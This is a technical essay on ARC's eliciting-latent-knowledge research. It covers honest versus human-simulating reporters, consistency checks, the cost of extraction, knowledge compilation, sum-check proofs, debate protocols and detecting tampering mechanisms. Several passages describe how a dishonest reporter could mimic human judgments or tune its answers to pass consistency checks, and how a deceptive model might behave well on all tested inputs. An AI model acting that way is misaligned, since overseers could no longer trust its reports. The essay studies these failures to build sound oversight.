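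The earliest layer that fits the training data can also be misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 systematically classified true statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Late layers can still hold the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a model whose final layer held both the truth and the label of the answer it was supposed to give, and probes could read each separately. A penalty on late layers could therefore needlessly rule out an honest reporter.

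Contest entrants proposed several variations. One lets the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables for each question. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, with no way to know in advance where a given fact will be. Another variation shows each of many reporters a random subset of the variables, in the hope that some subsets are enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, because nearly every subset that allows translation would also allow simulation.

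Compressing the predictor's state seems more promising. A second model would discard as much information as possible while keeping enough to answer a large set of questions, and the reporter would receive only what remained. The best compression would rely on human simulation, because it could discard everything that has no meaning to people. But the obvious way to find that compression is to list every possible world, which is infeasible. ARC does not know whether there is an approximation that takes little compute, and accepts that this approach seems to make dishonest reporting harder.

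### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator considers each case separately, so its answers might be inconsistent. For instance, it might report tampering when people can see it but deny it in an otherwise identical case where they can't. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising such inconsistencies.

In their worked example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. On average, the vault's actions have a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns tampering a 49% probability in those cases. A person can see the memory accesses but not their effect, and still assigns tampering a 1% probability.

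The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. The human simulator takes this figure from the predictor and uses the person's beliefs to explain it. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator assigns about half of the cases to each. Either one is enough to explain the footage, so the simulator hardly ever reports both.

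| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | about 25% | about 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault connects them. Training could penalise this kind of correlation.

Checks across many cases could be very hard to pass, because a reporter that looks at one case at a time doesn't know which other cases people will compare it with, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a checker with little computing power. A single prover can convince the checker only of claims that can be verified with a polynomial amount of memory. Two provers who cannot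 communicate can establish many more claims, because they would have to keep a false story consistent without knowing what the checker asked the other. Christiano and colleagues hope that telling the truth would similarly be the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

A dishonest reporter could instead learn to pass the checks. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. To adjust them in the right direction, it must determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe after a given kind of action. The obvious way to do this is to run the predictor on many such cases, which could easily take longer than honest translation.

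Christiano and colleagues avoid this computation by giving the reporter an intermediate model that is slightly better than the human's. If the human's network has *N* nodes, the intermediate model might have 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. Running the intermediate model 1,000 times would process 2,000*N* nodes. A translator that read only one in a million of the predictor's nodes would still read 10⁶*N*, 500 times as many.

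Such a small model may not be good enough. It would miss most of the predictor's knowledge, and if the vault's actions relied on something represented only in the predictor, the reporter could not identify which correlations to remove. The counterexample works if the largest human errors cause most of the suspicious correlations and are the easiest to notice. The dishonest reporter would then fail a few more checks than the translator, but its lower time penalty would outweigh those failures.

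Making the consistency penalty much larger than the time penalty may not help. People's expectations contain systematic errors, so an honest reporter will sometimes violate them, and a reporter that adjusts its answers to pass the consistency check could appear more consistent than an honest one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they call their argument that it would take little computation "very far from watertight".

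### The 2026 impossibility theorem

In summarising their impossibility theorem, Friedl and colleagues write that no feedback-based training strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. This does not necessarily rule out all of ARC's proposals.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same training behaviour is optimal for both goals. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set as working or faulty, but would overlook certain subtle bugs in other code. An agent that predicts the engineer's verdict does perfectly in training and then approves code with those bugs. A training strategy that could return any agent with perfect training behaviour could return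 this one. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every agent that does optimally in training is dishonest.

This theorem doesn't account for the computation needed for inference or for translation, which ARC's argument compares. It assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model, however hard inference is, and that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so there is nothing to translate. An agent in the formalism is a rule that assigns a policy to each situation it might face, so two programs that follow the same rule count as the same agent even if one takes a million times as long to run.

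Training might be able to distinguish the two goals when computation is limited. The theorem's argument requires only that the best possible behaviour be the same for both. A human simulator that had to answer within a second might make mistakes that a direct translator could avoid by reusing the predictor's inference, and the labels would then favour the translator. ARC hopes to get this advantage from harder training questions.

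The formal theorem also covers fewer strategies than the summary suggests. It applies only to strategies that are indifferent between the agents that perform optimally in training. Under the paper's definition, a training strategy can include changes to the agent's architecture and learning algorithm, such as a penalty on internal computation. If such a penalty reliably led training to the direct translator, the strategy would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out ARC's penalties, but it gives no reason to think they work, since a penalty that reliably selected the human simulator would also fall outside its scope.

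A strategy also counts as indifferent if it might return either agent "for all the developers know". The theorem therefore still applies to developers who add a time penalty without knowing which reporter is faster. To avoid this, they would need a good argument that translation takes less computation for their particular predictor and training questions, and ARC's counterexamples show how hard it is to make such an argument for every predictor.

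Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering, so only one reporter would have to notice the theft. Varying the penalties helps if they fail in different situations, but every penalty based on time could fail if the predictor is so large that translation is always the slowest method.

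## Can extraction cost less than the predictor?

An honest reporter that needed a thousand times as much computation as the predictor would be of little use, because companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Christiano and colleagues therefore compare every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would have trained if nobody needed to question it. A model that also answers questions should take only slightly more computation to train than the benchmark, and it should predict about as well as the benchmark when nobody is asking it anything.

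Ideally, according to a footnote, the extra computation needed for honest answers should grow more slowly than the benchmark's computation. Suppose that training the benchmark takes 10²⁰ steps and getting honest answers takes another 10¹⁹, or 10% more. If the extra computation grows with the square root of the benchmark's, a benchmark that takes 10²² steps needs only another 10²⁰, or 1% more.

This budget allows the reporter's training computation to grow by a larger factor than the predictor's. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much computation as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110% of the benchmark to 120%, while a change to the predictor that doubled its computation would raise the total to 210%.

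The limit on computation rules out some methods that might otherwise work. One is to have AI assistants do research until people understand everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues think this could easily take much more computation than training the predictor. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds the way it does. The second model might need far more training.

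Studying a finished predictor could be quicker than rediscovering what it has learned. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who hand us the code of a simulation we live in. Working out its rules from the inside might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the running code to familiar objects might take only a few years. They don't expect anyone to have time for such a study. The thought experiment only suggests that a correct translation exists and that people could recognise it.

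### Why the reporter may not outgrow the predictor

Translation can get more complicated as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room as the predictor models it at lower and lower levels, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and finally fields. Each extra layer could make the translator longer and slower, and they see no obvious upper limit.

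The reporter arguably needs at most as much computation as the predictor, plus a fixed amount to model what people mean by words such as "diamond" and "vault". Suppose the predictor relies on the diamond's location to get the footage right. Running the predictor then computes that location in some form, so a reporter could obtain it by rerunning the whole predictor. The model of what people mean doesn't grow with the predictor. If the predictor takes 10¹² steps and the model of what people mean takes 10⁹, adding the reporter roughly doubles the running time.

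A translator could avoid most of the extra computation by sharing the predictor's work instead of repeating it. If it always took 0.1% as many steps as the predictor, its number of steps would grow without limit as predictors grew, but it would add only 0.1% to the running time.

The argument's weak point is that it counts the computation for the predictor and for the human's concepts, but not for connecting them. Christiano and colleagues mention a worst case in which identifying human concepts inside a predictor is more complex than the predictor. For example, a program that applies the laws of physics to every atom in the vault could be short, while a definition of "person" in terms of atoms would be very long. But running that program would take an enormous number of steps, so the translation could still be quick by comparison. The limit is therefore more convincing for the reporter's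 running time than for its length, and a longer reporter may take more data and training to find.

### Answers the predictor has not worked out

The argument also applies only to what the predictor computes in order to predict. Suppose the predictor stores the diamond's coordinates and the positions of the vault's walls. Checking whether the diamond is inside the vault then takes only one more comparison. Other questions can take much more work, even when the stored facts determine the answer. If the predictor also stores a thief's fuel supply and the locations of 60 hiding places, those facts determine whether the thief could visit all 60 on one tank, but working out the answer is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

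There is no limit to how hard such questions can get or how many there are, so a reporter that had to answer every question settled by the predictor's facts could need any amount of extra computation, however small the predictor was. Christiano and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which an AI system makes long-run predictions about society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. One could use those principles to derive what a particular person believes, but the system would not have done so.

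One response is to require honest answers only about facts the predictor uses to make its predictions. That restores the limit, but it could exclude the fact people care about. For example, once a thief has put a screen in front of the camera, the predictor may no longer need to compute what happens behind it, even though its model of the thief might still determine where the diamond goes.

People can often find an upper limit on the computation needed to answer a particular question by breaking it into smaller ones. Suppose the question is whether the thief had the diamond when leaving the building, and the predictor has stored where everything was when the screen went up. If simulating one second of the theft takes 10⁶ steps and the thief leaves after 1,000 seconds, the simulation takes 10⁹ steps. Comparing the final positions of the thief and the diamond adds very few, so about 10⁹ steps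 are enough, though a much faster method may exist. This works because the simulation runs forward in time. A question that requires working backward from the footage may not break into easy pieces.

The vault example also requires only a few kinds of answer. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know whether the ordinary explanation of the footage is true. For example, the person on camera may look like the person who was there yesterday because it is the same person, or because someone has substituted a double. If there is a double, the reporter doesn't have to explain how the substitution worked. Christiano and colleagues would even accept a reporter that attributed the resemblance to chance, as long as it didn't say this was the same person. A reporter limited to such questions can be computationally feasible even if one that answers everything is not.

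### Finding a reporter that is cheap to run

Limiting the reporter's running time does not limit how long it takes to find the reporter, as the hidden coin example of Kearns and colleagues shows. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to try. Gradient descent, the usual training method, avoids trying them all by improving a network through many small adjustments, but it is not guaranteed to reach the honest reporter.

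A search that tests reporters by running them can finish quickly only if the reporter it returns runs quickly, at least on the training questions. So a proof that training finds an honest reporter in reasonable time would usually also show that the reporter runs in reasonable time.

Christiano and colleagues allow a developer either to train the predictor and reporter together with a modified objective, or to train the predictor first and then fine-tune it to answer questions. The hope is that training both together is not much harder than training the predictor alone. Gradient descent builds the predictor's representation of the diamond gradually, so a reporter trained alongside it might only have to follow a series of small changes, while a reporter added at the end would have to find the finished representation all at once. This argument is not a proof, and even if it holds, the reporter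 that follows those changes may not be the direct translator.

Training the reporter together with the predictor cannot help with a fact that the predictor never learns, such as how the hidden coins landed, because there is no learning for the reporter to follow.

The Alignment Research Center later approached the problem through explanations of a model's behaviour, aiming to point to a hidden fact by finding the reason for certain correlations in the model's output. According to its blog, a formal definition of "explanation" would turn finding one into a well-posed search problem, with a plausible argument that the search is tractable. Such an argument is much weaker than an algorithm with a known running time. The center also considers finding explanations a relatively unambitious goal, so if that proved intractable, it would be an important obstacle to interpretability in general.

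### Compiling a network

If people will ask many questions about the same model, it can make sense to do most of the work before the first one. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) describes this approach for logical formulas. A compiler translates a formula once into a form that allows a large class of questions to be answered in polynomial time, so the initial work is spread over all the questions.

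The small formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃) shows how this works. If *x*₁ is true, the formula reduces to *x*₃, and if *x*₁ is false, it reduces to *x*₂. A compiled version is therefore

[*x*₁ and *x*₃ and (*x*₂ or not *x*₂)] or [not *x*₁ and *x*₂ and (*x*₃ or not *x*₃)].

The terms in round brackets are always true, but they ensure that both halves mention every variable. This form has three useful properties:

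- The parts joined by an "and" have no variables in common, so for independent coins one can multiply their probabilities.
- The parts joined by an "or" can never both be true, so one can add their probabilities.
- The parts joined by an "or" mention the same variables, so one can take an observation into account by changing a few inputs.

With fair coins, every variable and every negation starts with the value 1/2. The first half of the formula gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, and so does the second, for a total of 1/2. To find the probability that the formula holds and *x*₃ is true, we set "not *x*₃" to zero and recalculate. The halves now give 1/4 and 1/8, for a total of 3/8. Dividing 3/8 by 1/2 gives 3/4, the probability of *x*₃ given that the formula holds. Each new question takes one pass through the compiled form, with no new search. Networks with ordinary probability tables need extra variables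 to represent the table entries, but the method is the same.

Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen compiled forms and find that imposing more conditions on a form tends to make questions easier to answer but the form larger. At one extreme, the form is a list of all the solutions. They call producing a small enough form the main computational bottleneck of the approach.

Compilation isn't always the fastest method in practice. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that most compilers produce a form suited to computing probabilities, even when the task is only to find the most probable explanation. A less restricted and potentially smaller form would be enough for that task, so solvers that work on the original problem can be faster.

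### When advance work pays off

Suppose that direct inference takes 10⁹ steps per question, while compiling the network takes 10¹⁴ steps once and 10⁴ steps per question after that. For *N* questions, the totals are equal when

*N* × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ + *N* × 10⁴,

which gives *N* ≈ 100,001. Below about 100,000 questions, compiling wastes computation. For a million questions, direct inference takes 10¹⁵ steps and the compiled form about 10¹⁴, a tenth as many.

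The SmartVault could easily pass that point, because it searches through many plans and a reporter should check each serious candidate. But the count starts again whenever the predictor changes. If the developers retrain the predictor after every 10,000 questions and have to compile it from scratch each time, the computation they save never makes up for the computation used to compile it.

Compilation could fit ARC's budget better than direct inference even before the break-even point, because the budget limits training and running separately. If training the predictor takes 10¹⁸ steps and running it takes 10⁷, compiling adds 0.01% to training, and each compiled answer adds 0.1% to a run. Direct inference adds nothing to training, but each answer takes a hundred times as long as the prediction, which breaks the requirement that the two models run in similar time.

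### Training a network to do the inference

Amortised inference also moves the work to an earlier stage, but it gives up exactness. The method draws many complete worlds from the model by forward sampling, then trains a network to predict the hidden variables from the observed ones. Each sample includes the correct hidden values, so nobody has to label them by hand. With enough samples and a large enough network, the best possible predictions are the correct conditional probabilities.

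Real networks fall short of that, especially in rare cases. If a certain kind of theft happens in one sampled world in a billion, a training set of ten billion worlds contains about ten examples. One could sample more thefts and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but only for kinds of theft that somebody has thought of. The hidden values are also in the predictor's own terms, so translating them for people is a separate task.

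The effect of the errors is easiest to measure where the right answer is known. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of making GPT2-large, a small, old language model, write a sentence containing three to five given words. At each step, the method has to estimate how likely the rest of the sentence is to include the words still missing. Calculating this exactly means summing over every possible continuation.

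Two of the methods, FUDGE and NADO, train a network to estimate this probability. With exact estimates, every sentence would contain all the required words. FUDGE's sentences did so 47.0% of the time on the test set, and NADO's did so 88.8% of the time on a separate development set. The failures result from estimation errors, but their frequency doesn't measure the size of those errors, since even a small one can lead the model into a sentence where the missing words no longer fit. Both methods also need new training data for each new family of constraints.

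### Replacing the model with a simpler one

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach with their own method, Ctrl-G. Instead of approximating the inference, they approximate the language model and then do exact inference in the approximation. The method has three steps:

1. Sample text from the language model and train a hidden Markov model to imitate it.
2. Write the constraint as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text word by word and accepts it if it meets the constraint.
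3. Before each new token, compute how likely the hidden Markov model is to reach an accepted text from each possible choice. Multiply these values by the language model's own probabilities, rescale and sample.

The hidden Markov model needs to be trained only once, whatever the constraints are. Generating *n* tokens then takes on the order of *n* × *m* × *h*² steps, where *m* is the number of transitions in the automaton and *h* is the number of hidden states. With 32 tokens, 10 transitions and 4,096 hidden states, that is about 5 × 10⁹ steps, compared with roughly 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts of that length in GPT-2's vocabulary.

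Ctrl-G met the constraint in every case. In a human evaluation of text editing, a version based on a 7-billion-parameter model scored over 30% higher than GPT-4 for text that was both fluent and within the constraints. But the perfect score requires only that the surrogate give dead ends a probability of zero. Its other probabilities can be quite wrong without breaking the constraint. Those errors would matter for a reporter, which would give the wrong answer if, for example, the surrogate gave a theft a probability of 1% when the predictor's model implied 60%.

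A surrogate can also be large compared with the original. *Norm-Q* (2025), which develops a way to compress these surrogates, starts from one with 223 million parameters for GPT2-large, which has 774 million. The surrogate, trained on 200,000 sentences sampled from GPT2-large, adds 29% to the parameter count. ARC hopes for slower growth than this, though compression may reduce the figure.

A more basic limitation is memory. A hidden Markov model carries information forward only in its current state, which with 4,096 states holds at most 12 bits, and each additional bit quadruples the inference time. Twelve bits may be enough to remember which of a few words are still missing, but that is far too little to track a vault full of people and equipment.

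Surrogates can do better on a narrow range of inputs. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies the same approach to mathematical reasoning. It samples 500 tokens from each of 2,000 starting points 1,000 times, a billion tokens in total. The starting points come from the same problems that the language model later trains on, and letting the surrogate overfit to them improved control. Overfitting is reasonable when the surrogate will only be used on those problems. The SmartVault, however, searches for plans unlike any that people have seen, and a surrogate fitted to ordinary plans is least reliable on those.

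### When advance work cannot help

Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result about checking whether a formula implies a given clause. Unless NP is contained in P/poly, no method can compile every formula into a polynomial-size form that allows all such checks to be done in polynomial time. This holds however long the compiler runs, because the obstacle is the size of its output.

To see why, take 300 variables. There are about 36 million possible clauses with three different variables. One master formula can contain all of them, each with a switch that disables the clause when it is off. Any satisfiability puzzle on these variables then corresponds to a set of switches that must be on. The puzzle is unsolvable exactly when the master formula implies the clause "at least one of these switches is off". We could therefore use a compiled master formula to solve every such puzzle quickly. If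 a small compiled form existed for every number of variables, it would serve as the advice that P/poly allows. Cooper's construction turns the master formula into a Bayesian network, so the same limit applies to exact inference in compiled networks.

This is a worst-case result about an artificial formula. A network with low treewidth has a small compiled form, and a trained predictor might have one for some other reason. Someone proposing to compile a predictor would need to show that it has a small compiled form.

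Amortised inference has a similar limit, which also applies to typical cases. A function is one-way against circuits if no network of feasible size can invert it on typical outputs, however the network's weights were obtained. The ordinary definition of a one-way function is weaker. It rules out inversion by efficient programs, but a network that contains the results of an enormous earlier computation might still succeed. If multiplying large primes is one-way against circuits, a network could train on 10¹⁵ products with their factors and still fail to factor nearly every new product.

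Advance work helps when every question depends on the same hard problem. In the hidden coin example, all the samples share one number *N*. If *N* is small enough to factor, one long computation to factor it makes every coin quick to read afterwards. A machine that picks new primes for each sample removes this advantage, because each product has to be factored separately.

### The cost in each case

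Whether extraction can take less computation than the predictor depends on how much of the answer the predictor has already worked out.

| State of the answer | Example | Running the reporter | Effect of advance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already computed | the location of a diamond that the predictor is tracking | usually a fraction of the predictor's run | little left to save |
| Derivable with little work | where the diamond went behind a screen, by simulating the thief | a limited addition | useful if there are many questions |
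| Infeasible to derive | the factors of a new product of large primes | no feasible amount is enough | none |

The table assumes someone has already found the reporter. A reporter for a fact the predictor already tracks may need very little compute to run but still be hard to find, or hard to tell apart from a human simulator.

Developers have some control over which row a question belongs to. If the diamond sits on a weight sensor and the predictor must also predict the sensor's readings, tracking the diamond behind the screen helps it do so. The question then moves from the second row to the first, and the extra work becomes part of training the predictor. This fails if the thief also tampers with the sensor, since the predictor could then predict the false reading without tracking the diamond.

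## Can an answer be checked without repeating the inference?

Anyone given a short piece of information called a witness can quickly check a "yes" answer to a question in NP, even if the answer was hard to find. A witness might be a solution to a formula or the prime factors of a large number. A model that has found a witness can prove its answer to people who don't trust it, without making them repeat the search.

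A probability has no such witness in general. In Cooper's network, one solution of the formula shows that P(*Y*) is above zero, and each further solution raises the lower bound. But a list of solutions doesn't show that there are no others, and if half of all settings of 300 variables satisfy the formula, the full list has 2²⁹⁹ entries. Even the claim that P(*Y*) is zero has no known short witness in general, because it means the formula has no solution.

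A claim such as "the probability of theft is 0.9%" therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as an interactive proof. A prover with a lot of computing power answers unpredictable questions from a verifier with very little, and the verifier has only a tiny chance of accepting a false claim.

### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. In *Lecture 4*, a set of Georgetown University slides, a prover uses it to convince a verifier of how many solutions a formula has. The formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₃), which has four solutions, is enough to show how the protocol works.

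The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula holds and 0 when it doesn't, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

*g* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂) × (1 − *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₃).

The number of solutions is the sum of *g* over all eight settings. The prover claims that this is 4. It then leaves *x*₁ as an unknown *X*, adds up *g* over the values of *x*₂ and *x*₃, and sends the result, (1 + *X*)(2 − *X*). The verifier substitutes 0 for *X* and gets 2, the number of solutions with *x*₁ false, then substitutes 1 and gets 2 again, the number with *x*₁ true. The two counts add up to 4, which matches the prover's claim.

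The prover could have made up a polynomial that passes this test, so the verifier picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in for *X*. The result is −18. The prover must now show that *g* adds up to −18 over the remaining variables when *x*₁ is 5. That number means nothing as a truth value, but the polynomial is still defined there. Each round removes one variable in this way:

| Round | Polynomial sent | Values at 0 and 1 | Must add up to | Next random number |
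|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + *X*)(2 − *X*) | 2 and 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 12*X* − 15 | −15 and −3 | −18 | 7 |
| 3 | 92 − 115*X* | 92 and −23 | 69 | 2 |

At 2, the last polynomial equals −138. The verifier now has a number for every variable, so it can compute *g*(5, 7, 2) directly. The result is −23 × 6 = −138, which matches, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed five solutions. It could send 2 + 2*X* − *X*², whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. But this polynomial differs from the true one everywhere except at 0. At 5 it gives −13 instead of −18, so the prover must defend another false claim. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the prover escapes only if the random number in some round happens to be one of them. Otherwise the verifier detects the lie through its own calculation at the end.

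In the real protocol, both sides keep only remainders after division by a large prime *q*. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) bounds the chance of fooling the verifier by *N* × *d* / *q*, where *N* is the number of variables and *d* is the polynomial's total degree. For 300 variables and 1,200 three-entry clauses, *d* is at most 3,600. The prime has to exceed 2³⁰⁰, the largest possible count, so that chance is below 10⁻⁸⁴. The verifier takes part in 300 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once, which a laptop could easily do.

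The prover still has to do the hard counting. Its first polynomial alone sums over 2²⁹⁹ settings for each value of *x*₁, and the protocol does not make that sum easier. A prover that had guessed the right total would fail, because it could not work out the polynomials.

The same method works for a Bayesian network, whose probabilities are also sums of products. To prove the 0.9% from the small vault, the prover would scale the table entries up to whole numbers and prove the two totals in Bayes' rule separately. The verifier would then divide one by the other. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a similar test for language-model agents. An agent receives a set of small tables, computes a weighted sum over at least 2²⁸⁸ assignments, and must prove the result by sum-check. The verifier has no stored answer to compare it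 with. To pass, the agent needs a much faster method than listing the assignments.

Sum-check is of limited use with a trained predictor for two reasons. It verifies exact totals, so it can't check the answers of a network that has learned to give good approximations. Its last step also requires the verifier to evaluate the model's polynomial, which takes an explicit formula for both the model and the question. Nobody has a formula for "the diamond is safe" in terms of a neural network's activations.

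### Debate with efficient provers

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider tasks that depend on human judgment, such as drafting a legal contract. They treat the human as a black box that answers questions. They point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false once a computation can consult a black box, so they add a second prover that competes with the first.

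In a debate, one model writes out an argument and another points to a step it considers wrong. A person judges only that step. If a full review of a contract took a million human judgments, the debate might need only a few. In earlier theory, the honest debater could need exponential computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments in these protocols stays constant as the task grows.

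The honest model must be able to write an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. This may be possible for a theft that the predictor inferred in a few thousand steps, but not for a sum over 2³⁰⁰ worlds that nobody can shorten.

Writing out the whole argument can also take too much work. In a recursive debate, a model splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and the process repeats. But a dishonest model can split its claim in a way that leaves nobody able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that claims a product of two large primes is itself prime. The model divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. A fast primality test shows both debaters that one of these subclaims is false, but the honest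 debater would have to factor the number to say which one.

In the 2025 protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the second, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover earns a reward only by correctly identifying a probability as too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, and the prover can earn hardly any reward.

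An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim itself and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the majority is wrong with probability at most 4ε. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is far less stable.

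The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes *q* × 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims per round. This term is 128 for two subclaims and about 10¹⁰ for ten, so the protocol is practical only with a few subclaims per round. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

When a true answer depends on subclaims that no feasible computation can settle, the estimator can defeat it just as it defeats a false one. This failure is safer than accepting a false answer. In the SmartVault, people would reject some good plans, but they wouldn't approve a plan merely because nobody could find the flaw in the argument for it.

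Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover can be enough when the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human's answers never changes the result. The verifier can then check a random sample of those answers. If changing any 1% of the answers leaves the result the same, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 human judgments, assuming that a cheating prover can do only feasible computations. No such method works for every computation, because in some of them a single wrong answer can change the result. For example, a conclusion about the diamond could rest on one sensor reading.

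### Two reasons for the same output

ARC's more recent work tries to find a method that doesn't need a reporter to state where the diamond is. Footage normally shows a safe diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief has put up a fake, the footage looks the same for a different reason. People might be able to detect this difference inside the predictor.

In 2022, Christiano asked in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* whether this is always feasible. The best hard case he could find was Fermat's test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes the test if, for a random number *a* below *n*, dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, 15 fails with *a* = 2 because the remainder is 8.

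A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. A prime *p* also passes, but for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is *p* itself, and *p* − 1 divides itself.

Suppose someone uses the test as a definition of "prime" and searches for a number that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans with good predicted footage may return a plan that fakes the footage.

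The Miller–Rabin test works better for primes because it also checks smaller powers. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the 560th and 280th powers both leave a remainder of 1, but the 140th leaves 67. So 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 could do that, so the test shows that 561 is composite without finding a factor.

Christiano did not know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart, but considered this weak evidence that none exists, because the idea of a "distinct mechanism" was too vague for anyone to search for counterexamples properly. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

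The arithmetic behind the hidden coin of Kearns and colleagues suggests a candidate counterexample. Let *N* be the product of two large primes. A number passes a test if it is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and the test can be computed quickly without knowing the primes. In a small example with *N* = 15, 4 passes because it is a square modulo both 3 and 5, and 2 passes because it is a square modulo neither. Under the quadratic residue assumption, nobody can feasibly tell these two kinds of passing numbers apart when *N* is large. ARC doesn't have the definition needed to decide whether they count as two mechanisms.

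Even where a good test exists, it may be hard to find. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they first found a fast test that reliably excluded Carmichael numbers. Gradient descent might likewise find a predictor that resembles Fermat's test but nothing that resembles Miller–Rabin. If no efficient way to detect tampering exists, rewarding honest answers will not help, because training cannot produce a reporter that detects tampering efficiently.

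### Matching random sampling

ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the alarm's probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while sampling until the alarm goes off would take around 10¹⁸.

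The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and some advice about their structure, and predicts the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. For example, with about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the network, the estimator's mean squared error should be no higher than that of sampling 10,000 times. The advice may be about as long as the list of weights.

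If the network had only one input, the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. With 100 bits of context, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, one for each context, which is far too many for the advice to list.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that the network's outputs on unexamined inputs resemble its outputs on examined ones. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights predicts an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust only for those 100 inputs, out of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, so its estimate would stay close to zero until the advice included a reason for the pattern. This matters for safety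 because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tries.

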